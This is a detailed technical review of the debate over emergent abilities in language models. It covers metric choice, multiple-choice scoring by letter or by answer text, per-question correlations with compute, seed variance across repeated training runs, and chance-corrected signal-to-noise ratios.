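At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics produced high emergence scores. Similarly, the BIG-bench cases on Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities involved only four metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice accuracy and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

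The often-quoted 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench results use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-bench often scores one task with several metrics, so real jumps should have appeared under the others too. They add that at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations, and a few of these will show jumps by chance.

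The paper then tested multiple choice more directly. It took tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumped and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This comparison covered four tasks and one model family. The paper includes MMLU, the best-known multiple-choice case, only as a published curve, which nobody had yet rescored.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly when scored on average error, but showed a sudden ability when scored on the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single images, but abruptly when they had to get several right in a row. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that one did so in any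 particular language model, and the paper states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in general.

### Whether exact success is what matters

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepts the calculations behind the rescoring but disputes their importance. He points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it is arbitrary and gives little evidence of whether the model can add. On this view, a jump in the rate of exactly correct answers is a real change for the user, even if the loss fell smoothly.

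Wei adds that a smooth substitute would be valuable if it predicted the jump, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. Cross-entropy had improved in the small LaMDA models, but his team could not tell from this when accuracy would rise. He also notes that the smoothness varies by task: on phonetic transliteration, the cross-entropy curve has a large kink.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete in training. The height she can jump grows steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% within a short period. Measuring height instead would remove the surprise. But Barak objects that many real tasks are chains of steps in which one error ruins the result. With 20 independent steps, increasing the reliability of each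 from 90% to 99% raises the chance of overall success from 12% to 82%. Researchers often can't tell in advance what steps a new task involves, so they may predict a large model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve.

Barak's point about long answers applies poorly to single-letter answers. On a multiple-choice exam, the user wants the right option to rank first, and that depends directly on the options' probabilities, not on producing a chain of correct tokens. The open factual question for multiple choice was whether anything improves while accuracy is at chance.

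### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 smaller training runs from scratch. They plotted results on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss (the model's average loss on its training text) rather than model size or compute.

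When plotted this way, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so two models with the same loss had about the same score. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems), scores stayed at the random level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. All 28 smaller runs, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to random on those four.

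For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the mean probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Mean probability began to improve only below the same threshold. This is a strong result because mean probability would have shown progress hidden by a shared letter bias, as with the earlier example of a model that always answers A. However, the researchers plotted probabilities rather than their logarithms, so mean log-probability could have started to improve sooner if the models had become less overconfident.

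The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues' main objection to the mirage argument is that such an improvement need not mean a model is doing better than guessing. On a balanced four-option exam, a model that gives all its probability to A on every question scores 1.5, and one that gives each letter 0.25 scores 0.75. A curve falling from 1.5 to 0.75 would look like steady progress, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 beats guessing, and on MMLU and C-Eval that came after the threshold.

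Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. The smallest model has a Brier score of about 0.25 on a Swahili proverbs task, which is implausibly good for questions with four options. They infer that the plotted scores are divided by the number of options. On that scale, giving every option equal probability scores 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model does better. If the inference is right, the smooth curves mostly show small models approaching these baseline scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes this as a shift in the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with a relevant baseline.

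The baseline test can be too strict, though. A model that puts all its probability on one letter and is right 40% of the time has a Brier score of 1.2, far worse than an even guess, even though its accuracy is above chance. This matters less for Du and colleagues' own exams, where accuracy and mean probability were also at chance. For LaMDA, the Brier curves alone can't show whether the smaller models had learned anything.

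A similar disagreement concerns *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), which followed models with up to 175 billion parameters on more than 70 multiple-choice BIG-bench tasks. It attributes rising scores to a gradual divergence between the likelihoods of correct and incorrect options. Du and colleagues note that the perplexity of the incorrect options also fell during training, and separated from that of the correct options only towards the end. They conclude that the perplexity of the correct answer is the wrong measure for multiple choice, because it can improve without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. The same objection applies to the log-probability of the correct letter when nobody records the log-probabilities of the other letters.

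Du and colleagues propose to redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher pre-training loss lack and models with lower loss have. If η is the threshold loss, performance above chance is zero until the loss falls below η, and after that it rises as the loss falls. With the amount of training data fixed, loss follows L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α, where L∞ is the part that no increase in size removes and α is now positive. Performance therefore leaves chance at

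N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smooth fall in loss thus leads to a particular model size at which scores start to move.

The curve bends at the threshold, and MMLU accuracy climbs gradually after it. This contradicts the claim that continuous scores make improvement smooth from the beginning, but it does not show a sudden jump to competence. The threshold of 2.2 is not universal, because the loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses between models trained on different data.

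The cause of the threshold is also uncertain. The same models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer. The RACE result counts against the idea that the models could not yet handle multiple-choice prompts at all, though later studies of single training runs link some jumps to models learning the answer letters.

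### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide large changes within groups of questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and grouped the questions by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily. The two trends offset each other for a while, and overall performance rose sharply when performance on easy questions began to improve again.

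The next table shows the mechanism with invented accuracies, for a test that is half easy and half hard.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 28% | 24% | 26% |
| 2 | 34% | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 31% | 21% | 26% |
| 4 | 45% | 23% | 34% |
| 5 (largest) | 68% | 34% | 51% |

A continuous score does not solve this problem, because averaging cancels opposite changes in probability just as it does opposite changes in accuracy. When Wu and Lo used a continuous score, performance still rose suddenly on MMLU and an arithmetic task, but not on a Persian question-answering task. The metric alone was therefore enough to explain the jump on the Persian task, but not the other two.

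In the mirage account, models below the threshold are improving but accuracy doesn't measure it. In Wu and Lo's data, the average also hides some decline, so a developer who sees a flat curve could learn more from splitting the questions by difficulty than from changing the metric. Wu and Lo use the split for forecasting. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, extrapolates the easy and hard groups separately from models below the threshold, then combines the results to estimate when performance on the whole test will rise sharply. This partly provides the prediction that Jason Wei had found missing, but it depends on the trends in each group continuing.

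In 2024, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues themselves reported that switching to the Brier score does not restore predictability on multiple-choice tests.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

More recent work no longer treats the jumps as simply real or illusory. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier plots are also flawed because they show only one training run per model size. If only some runs produce a model with a given skill, the curve can jump by chance when the run at one size fails to produce it and the run at the next size succeeds.

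They showed this first with small models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit ones. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds, and the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. A good result on that score still depends on every digit being right, while edit distance gives partial credit, so two continuous metrics can show different patterns on the same kind of task.

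Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much for MMLU, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They varied the share of MMLU questions and did 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter runs ended with an accuracy near 0%. At 10%, one group of runs was still near 0% and the other reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs reached about the guessing level or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with the 10% mixture.

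A continuous metric does not guarantee a smooth result. The negative log-likelihood on MMLU showed the same two groups at 10%, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5%, it showed groups that were not visible in accuracy. The loss on the training text, however, formed one smooth cluster.

A model that always names one of the options on a four-option exam should get about a quarter right. Zhao and colleagues attribute accuracies near 0% to format failure, meaning that these runs did not produce valid answers. Much of the split is therefore between models that have relearned to give valid answers and models that haven't, and the negative log-likelihood would separate those two groups even if both knew the same facts. Runs above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. The experiment doesn't divide the loss into option mass and option-restricted probability, so it is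 unknown how much each contributes.

By late 2026, reviewers accepted parts of both positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the mechanism inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, holds that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes of metric, question subset and prompt, and if experiments on the model's internals support it. It recommends experiments that intervene on the model, such as disabling part of a network to see whether the ability disappears.

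## Question-by-question analysis across five model families

Both sides in the dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly mostly compared averages over whole benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues instead analyzed each question separately in a 2024 paper, revised for the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025. They wanted to find the step at which scores stop tracking training compute when the log-probability of the correct option is converted into accuracy.

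### Models, questions and correlations

The analysis used open models from five families:

| Family | Models | Stages compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 8 checkpoints per size, up to 300 billion tokens |
| Cerebras-GPT | 7 sizes, 111 million to 13 billion | finished models, about 20 training tokens per parameter |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 7 checkpoints per size, up to 3 trillion and 2.4 trillion tokens |
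| INCITE | 7 billion | 6 checkpoints, 240 billion to 1 trillion tokens |
| LLM360 Amber | 7 billion | 13 checkpoints, up to 1.26 trillion tokens |

INCITE's results differed slightly from the others, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that its training data contained some of the test questions.

The twelve benchmarks included ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and tests of reading, common sense and mathematics. The researchers treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate test. For each question, they recorded the correct option's log-probability, probability and option-restricted probability, along with the Brier score and accuracy. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with training compute across models within a family.

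They used three kinds of correlation, all ranging from −1 to 1. Spearman's compares the models' ranking by score with their ranking by compute. Kendall's counts the pairs of models that come in the same order in both rankings. Pearson's measures how closely the points fit a straight line. Each benchmark has a distribution of correlations, one per question, and the researchers report the share of questions whose correlation is above a given value.

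Some of these correlations are calculated from only a few models. With six checkpoints, about 5% of random orderings have a Spearman correlation above 0.75, so chance could make some of the correlations high, but not most of them.

### From log-probability to accuracy on ARC Challenge

Schaeffer and colleagues use ARC Challenge as their main illustration, with Spearman correlations:

| Score | Step in the calculation | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
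|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of correct option | starting point | about 90% |
| Probability of correct option | exponentiate | unchanged |
| Option-restricted probability | divide by the total for all the options | about 40% |
| Brier score | add up squared differences over the options | almost unchanged |
| Accuracy | check which option is highest | lower again |

The 90% figure held in every family, but it applies to the text of the answer, not its letter. The researchers ran the open-source LM Evaluation Harness with its default settings. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists those settings, which score ARC by answer text and MMLU by letter. The ARC log-probability is not corrected for length. Dividing it by the answer's length in bytes would not change the rank correlations, because a given answer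 has the same length for every model. The result therefore also applies to bits per byte on individual questions.

Exponentiating the log-probabilities changes nothing in the table because it preserves their order, and Spearman's and Kendall's correlations depend only on order. Pearson's correlation can change. Suppose the log-probability rises in equal steps over five checkpoints, from −18.4 to −9.2. Its Pearson correlation with the checkpoint number is 1, but the correlation for the probability is only 0.76 because nearly all of the increase in probability comes at the last checkpoint.

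Across the other benchmarks and families, Schaeffer and colleagues found the same general ordering, from the strongest correlation with compute to the weakest:

log-probability ≥ probability > option-restricted probability ≥ Brier score > accuracy

The ordering held in at least 82.4% of cases for Pearson's correlation, 85.6% for Spearman's and 90.4% for Kendall's, where a case is one benchmark and one model family, summarised by one of four statistics. The researchers counted only strict inequalities, but log-probability and probability always tie under Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, so the percentages for those two must leave out the comparison between log-probability and probability.

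Three of the four statistics usually rank the scores identically, so agreement among them adds little independent support. These three are the mean correlation, the area under the curve that shows the share of questions above each correlation value, and the distance from a perfect set of correlations. The fourth is the median correlation. Because correlations lie between −1 and 1, the area always equals the mean plus 1. With the usual (first-order) Wasserstein distance, the distance from perfection is 1 minus the mean whenever the mean is positive. MMLU also supplies 57 of the 69 benchmarks if each subject counts as one, so an ordering that held only on MMLU would still hold in 83% of cases.

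Accuracy's correlation is also low partly because accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, so it can't rise steadily. Suppose a model is tested at eight checkpoints and gets a question wrong at first, then right from some point on. If the switch comes halfway, the Spearman correlation is 0.87. If the model gets the question right only at the last checkpoint, the correlation is 0.58, which is below the 0.75 line even though the model never went from right to wrong. If the model is right at every checkpoint, the correlation is undefined.

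This can't explain the larger fall from 90% to 40%, which happens between two continuous scores. The only new input to the calculation at that step is the probability of the wrong options.

### Probability that moves among the wrong options

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a four-option question on which the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but wrong if a single wrong option has all of it. The log-probability of the correct option is −0.916 in both cases, while the Brier score is 0.48 in the first and 0.72 in the second.

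A model always answers correctly when the correct option's option-restricted probability is above 0.5. With four options, it always answers wrongly when that probability is below 0.25, because some other option must then be higher. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. Many questions are likely to be in that range when a model is only slightly better than guessing, which is when a developer most wants to know whether accuracy is about to rise.

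Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such shifts don't cancel out over a large benchmark, even though one wrong option's gain is another's loss. Suppose a model gives the correct option 0.30 on every question and 0.233 to each of the three wrong ones, so its accuracy is 100%. At the next checkpoint, one randomly chosen wrong option on each question gains 0.10 and another loses 0.10. The average probability of a wrong option is still 0.233, but every question now has a wrong option at 0.333. Accuracy falls to zero, because the other option's loss does nothing to restore the correct answer. The Brier score rises only from 0.653 to 0.673.

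This shows that the average probability of the wrong options is not enough to calculate accuracy, but a benchmark's average accuracy can still rise smoothly when answers to single questions are unpredictable. Suppose the chance of answering any ARC Challenge question correctly rises from 30% to 51% over eight checkpoints, in steps of 3 points, and each answer is otherwise random. The expected correlation between checkpoint number and getting a single question right is then about 0.14. For accuracy averaged over 1,172 questions, the correlation with checkpoint number is about 0.98.

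Researchers disagree about how predictable the averages are in practice. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found predictable scaling in only 39% of the cases it reviewed, whereas *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits accuracy with a two-parameter law when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

Schaeffer and colleagues also report that as compute grows, probability rises on correct and incorrect options alike, as Wei and colleagues had seen in LaMDA. But the two probabilities are only loosely related. Among cases with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, which might predict when an answer will change, but they did not test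 any such forecasts.

### A score can follow compute without following knowledge

The high correlations for log-probability are good evidence that it changes steadily as models train. But Du and colleagues' objection to the perplexity of the correct answer also applies here, because more training makes almost any sensible English more probable, including the wrong options. The next table shows an extreme case with invented numbers for a two-option question in the answer-text format.

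| Checkpoint | Probability of correct text | Log-probability of correct text | Probability of wrong text | Option-restricted probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | −18.4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.40 | wrong |
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | −16.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 | right |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | −13.8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | wrong |
| 4 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | −11.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.67 | right |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | −9.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.33 | wrong |

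On this question, the correct text becomes ten thousand times more probable, and its log-probability has a perfect Spearman correlation with training compute. The correlation is −0.3 for the option-restricted probability and zero for accuracy. The model has become more fluent but no better at choosing the answer. The log-probability of the wrong text also correlates perfectly with compute, so such a correlation is not enough to make something a good measure of progress.

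Restricting the probability to the options removes anything that raises all their probabilities by the same factor. Some of the fall from 90% to 40% may therefore come from removing improvements in general fluency, which a test of science knowledge shouldn't measure. The rest may be noise in how the model compares the options. The correlations alone can't distinguish the two. A simple check would be to calculate the same correlations for each wrong option and see how much higher the correct option's are.

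The choice of checkpoints makes high correlations easier to reach. In the 2024 version of the study, the eight checkpoints of Pythia-12B were taken after 2 million, 64 million, 2 billion, 6 billion, 20 billion, 60 billion, 200 billion and 300 billion tokens of training. A model trained on 2 million tokens has barely begun to learn English. Suppose a score rises through the first four checkpoints, jumps at the fifth, and then falls at each later one while staying above the first four values. Its Spearman correlation with compute is still 0.76. A question can therefore pass the 0.75 mark even if its score gets worse from 20 billion to 300 billion tokens, the part of training in which a team is most likely to compare checkpoints.

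### MMLU and the answer letters

The study's MMLU results are the most directly relevant to the letter log-probability. Versions of the evaluation program before 0.4.0 listed the lettered options but scored the text of each one. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the December 2023 release, version 0.4.0, so their MMLU results probably use the letters. They plotted all 57 subjects separately and describe the same weakening from log-probability to accuracy in each as in the benchmarks scored by text.

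The same pattern may have a different cause in the letter format. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, which was trained on a text collection called the Pile. On ARC Easy, it scored 72.4% by answer text and 26.5% by letter. On MMLU, it scored 24.5% by letter. They read the model's output and found that it was failing to follow the format. They warn that if letters had been the standard from the start, researchers might have concluded that the Pile was bad training data and spent a lot of computing time looking for the fault.

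Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were also trained on the Pile, and their largest models are smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, so they were probably close to chance on MMLU by letter throughout. If the log-probability of the correct letter still rose with compute in these families, the most likely reason is that option mass rose. Their option-restricted probabilities would then mostly reflect a preference for certain letters, which can change between checkpoints even when the model's knowledge doesn't. In that case the weaker correlation is more informative, because it correctly reflects how little progress the models were making on the subjects.

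OLMo and Amber were trained on different data and for longer, so this explanation may not fit them. Testing it would require plotting option mass separately for each family.

### Later work on the wrong options

More recent studies have examined the wrong options directly, mostly by changing them or by comparing different models. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) varied the number of options from 2 to 35 and tested small models that assign a probability to each option after reading the question and all its options. The log-odds of a correct answer, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of wrong options, with a slope between 0.68 and 0.88. At a slope of 0.8, a model that is right 80% of the time with one wrong option would be right 62% of the time with three and 41% with nine.

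The content of the wrong options matters as well as their number. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions. With five four-option questions, for example, a model must match each question to an answer from a shared list of 20, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20. A model that recognises the right answer can still select it, as long as no other option in the pool also fits, but a model that had picked the least implausible of four options may now choose an answer that belongs to another question. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the "elimination credit". Some of a model's ordinary multiple-choice score therefore reflects how easy the wrong options were to rule out.

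*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) comes closest to what Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. Its statistical model uses the share of probability that each language model gives to every option on every question, whereas older methods of this kind use only whether the answer was right. It can therefore distinguish two models that miss the same question if one nearly chose the correct option and the other put almost all its probability on a wrong one. However, the method describes a given collection of models. Predicting when a model in training will start to answer correctly would also require knowing how each option's share changes as compute increases.

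## Ten identical training runs with different random seeds

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model ten times to measure how much benchmark scores vary by chance. The runs all used Meta's Llama 2 architecture and the same training text in the same order, and differed only in the random seed for the starting parameters.

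Each run trained on 210 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 10 billion, for a total of 21. Each used about 9 × 10²¹ operations by the approximation C ≈ 6ND, close to the level at which Wei and colleagues had found that older models still scored at chance on MMLU. One run occupied 256 GPUs for about two and a half days, so few teams can afford to repeat the experiment.

### How the study measured luck and progress

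Madaan and colleagues use "seed variance" to mean the standard deviation of the ten models' scores at each checkpoint, averaged over the 21 checkpoints.

Monotonicity describes how steadily a score improves within a run. It is Kendall's correlation between the run's scores and a list in perfect order. Twenty-one checkpoints make 210 pairs, so if no scores tie,

monotonicity = (pairs where the later checkpoint is better − pairs where it is worse) / 210

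A value of 0.95 means that the later checkpoint was better in about 205 of the 210 pairs, while a value of 0.09 means it was better in about 114, slightly more than half.

The signal-to-noise ratio uses only the final checkpoints:

signal-to-noise ratio = mean of the ten final scores / standard deviation of the ten final scores

The study reports monotonicity and the signal-to-noise ratio for both accuracy and a continuous score. On multiple-choice tests, the continuous score is a probability, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text and the appendix call it the probability of the predicted answer, while a figure caption calls it the probability of the correct answer. The difference matters because the probability of the predicted answer measures only how confident a model is.

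The published numbers fit the caption better. On MMLU in the letter format, the continuous score averaged 0.2511, which is about what guessing would produce if the score is the probability of the correct letter. The predicted letter has the highest probability of the four, so its probability can't be below 0.25 if the four sum to 1. For that probability to average 0.2511, the split would have to be almost perfectly even on nearly every question, which is unlikely in weak models that tend to favour certain letters.

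The study most likely also rescales the probabilities so that the options sum to one, which makes the score the option-restricted probability of the correct option. A whole sentence normally has a tiny probability, but the averages were 0.28 on a test with four possible sentence endings and 0.54 on a test with two possible answers. A rescaled score would exclude any gain that comes only from a rise in option mass. The appendix mentions log-probability as an alternative, but the study used it only on tests with written answers, so the ten runs provide no direct evidence about the letter log-probability.

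### How steadily the scores rose

Madaan and colleagues ran MMLU in both formats, which lets us compare a change of format with a change of metric. Three of their other tests are also useful here. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short description. In COPA, it chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. AGIEval contains questions from exams such as the American law school admission test. The seed variance in the table is in percentage points of accuracy.

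| Test | Questions | Final accuracy | Seed variance | Monotonicity, accuracy | Monotonicity, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU by letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| MMLU by answer text | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
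| AGIEval | 2,546 | 23.4% | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The paper doesn't specify the format for the last four tests. ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and COPA probably used answer text, since models that were guessing on MMLU when answering by letter could hardly have reached 70% on HellaSwag by letter.

On MMLU, the format made far more difference than the metric. In the letter format, replacing accuracy with probability raised monotonicity from 0.09 to 0.15, while keeping accuracy and switching to answer text raised it to 0.95. The rise to 0.15 could be a faint trend or noise. If checkpoints were in random order, monotonicity for one run would have a standard deviation of 0.16. Averaging ten independent runs would reduce that to 0.05, but the real uncertainty is larger because these runs shared their training data and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

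Using probability instead of accuracy helped most on COPA, where monotonicity rose from 0.56 to 0.90. COPA has only 100 questions, so one changed answer moves accuracy by a percentage point, which can easily reverse the order of two checkpoints. However, probability may rise more steadily partly because the models grow more confident, since overconfidence can raise mean probability.

The paper's main text says the continuous score did better than accuracy in "almost all cases", which is more accurate than a caption stating that its monotonicity was higher on every benchmark. The largest exception was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 maths word problems with written answers, where monotonicity was 0.74 for accuracy and 0.30 for the continuous score. On AGIEval it was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.29 for the continuous score, and on HellaSwag both were 0.99.

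GSM8K is relevant because its continuous score was the negative log-likelihood of the target answer, which is closer to the letter log-probability than the scores in the table are. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the same kind of score did better than accuracy, with a monotonicity of 0.98 against 0.79. Together, the two results show that log-likelihood isn't always the steadier score, but both tests have long written answers, and the log-probability of a single letter may behave differently.

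### How large a difference has to be

Seed variance determines how far apart the scores of two training runs must be before luck is an unlikely explanation. If a team trains one model on each of two datasets, luck affects both scores, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times the standard deviation across seeds. At the usual 95% level, the two accuracies would have to differ by about 1.6 points on MMLU by letter, 0.6 points on MMLU by answer text and 2.2 points on ARC Challenge.

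Madaan and colleagues report that seed variance is generally well below the 95% confidence interval that comes from having a limited number of questions. But this compares one standard deviation with almost two standard errors. Compared with one standard error, the standard deviation across seeds is larger on MMLU by letter (0.57 points against 0.37) and smaller on MMLU by answer text (0.22 against 0.40).

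Ten models guessing independently on MMLU would differ by about 0.37 points, so the letter-format runs varied more than guessing would explain. One possible cause is that each run tended to pick one particular letter, which varied between runs, and some letters are correct slightly more often than others.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) also repeated training runs, using eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly even when only the starting parameters changed, although HellaSwag was relatively stable, as Madaan and colleagues also found.

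van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained smaller models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. Their seeds also changed how the training text was divided into batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with sudden spikes in training loss. Yet on ARC Easy and another science test, models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two runs can therefore have the same accuracy while getting many different questions right. All the models were at chance on ARC Challenge, and the study didn't measure the probability of the correct answer. Its checkpoints are public, though, so other researchers could add that measurement. Those of Madaan and colleagues are not.

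### Why a score at chance can look precise

The signal-to-noise ratios seem to be much stronger evidence for using probability. On MMLU by letter, the ratio was 52 for accuracy and 348 for probability, and the continuous score had the higher ratio on every benchmark where Madaan and colleagues compared the two. They suggest that continuous scores may therefore be better for comparing models.

But the ratio divides the mean score by the standard deviation, and most of that mean can be what a model would score by guessing. Ten models that each scored between 24.9% and 25.1% would have a very high ratio despite doing no better than chance. The ratio also depends on whether the results are reported as accuracy or as error rate. On MMLU by letter, the ten models' mean accuracy is 25.86%, so their mean error rate is 74.14%. The standard deviation is 0.49 points for both, but the ratio is 52 for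 accuracy and 151 for error rate.

Much of probability's advantage in the ratio of mean to standard deviation arises because the probabilities in these runs are closer to chance than the accuracies are, and less spread out. The answer-text accuracies on MMLU, for example, have a mean of 37.47% and a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Averaging each one with the chance level, with 90% of the weight on chance, would change the mean to 26.25% and the standard deviation to 0.012 points. The ratio would rise from about 300 to almost 2,200, although the new scores would contain no new information.

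Subtracting the chance level from the mean before dividing removes this effect:

chance-corrected ratio = (mean − chance level) / standard deviation

The last two columns of the next table were calculated for this report by applying this formula to the rounded means and standard deviations that Madaan and colleagues published, so they are approximate. For HellaSwag, the published standard deviation of 0.0001 is too coarsely rounded, so the calculation uses 0.00015, derived from the published ratio.

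| Test | Chance level | Published ratio, accuracy | Published ratio, probability | Chance-corrected, accuracy | Chance-corrected, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU by letter | 25% | 52 | 348 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| MMLU by answer text | 25% | 303 | 678 | 104 | 50 |
| ARC Challenge | 25% | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 608 | 1,921 | 380 | 220 |
| COPA | 50% | 39 | 662 | 14 | 47 |
| AGIEval | 22.5% | 25 | 255 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

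The apparent sevenfold advantage on MMLU by letter disappears. Both scores are less than two standard deviations above chance, so neither is very useful for tracking progress. Probability still does better on ARC Challenge and COPA, while accuracy does better on HellaSwag and on MMLU by answer text.

Several of these differences are too small to rely on. A standard deviation from ten runs is a rough estimate, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. As a rule of thumb, one ratio should be at least twice the other before the difference means much. The difference is well above that threshold for COPA, borderline for MMLU by answer text, and below it for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. A standard deviation also describes the runs poorly if they form two separate groups, as in some of the MMLU experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

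The corrected ratio also doesn't directly show how well a score can distinguish two training datasets. It measures how far the models have risen above guessing, but a team choosing between datasets needs to know how much the choice changes the score. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines signal as the spread of scores among many models.

### Choosing the right zero

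The correction depends on knowing what a model without relevant knowledge would score. The expected score from blind guessing is exactly 25% on ARC Challenge, because Madaan and colleagues removed the seven questions that had three or five options. It is 50% on COPA, which always has two options, and 25% on HellaSwag, which always has four.

AGIEval shows how much an error in the chance level can affect the result. Madaan and colleagues list chance as 20%, which would be correct if every question had five options. *Lion* (2023), a study of how to train small chat models, gives the number of questions and options in each of the benchmark's eight English parts. These add up to the same total of 2,546 questions, but only 1,263 have five options and the other 1,283 have four, so chance is about 22.5%. The corrected ratio for probability would be about 30 with chance set at 20%, which looks like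 clear evidence of learning, but it is 1.7 with the correct chance level.

For MMLU by letter, the chance score is only approximately 25%. Moore, Roberts and colleagues found in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* that models' built-in preferences for certain letters significantly affect MMLU results. If one letter were correct on 26% of the questions, a model that always chose it would score 26%, slightly above the ten-run average of 25.86%. A model that gave that letter a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.20 would give the correct answer a mean probability of 0.252, also slightly above the observed 0.2511. A small imbalance in the answer key could therefore account for the ten models' entire gain over chance on both scores.

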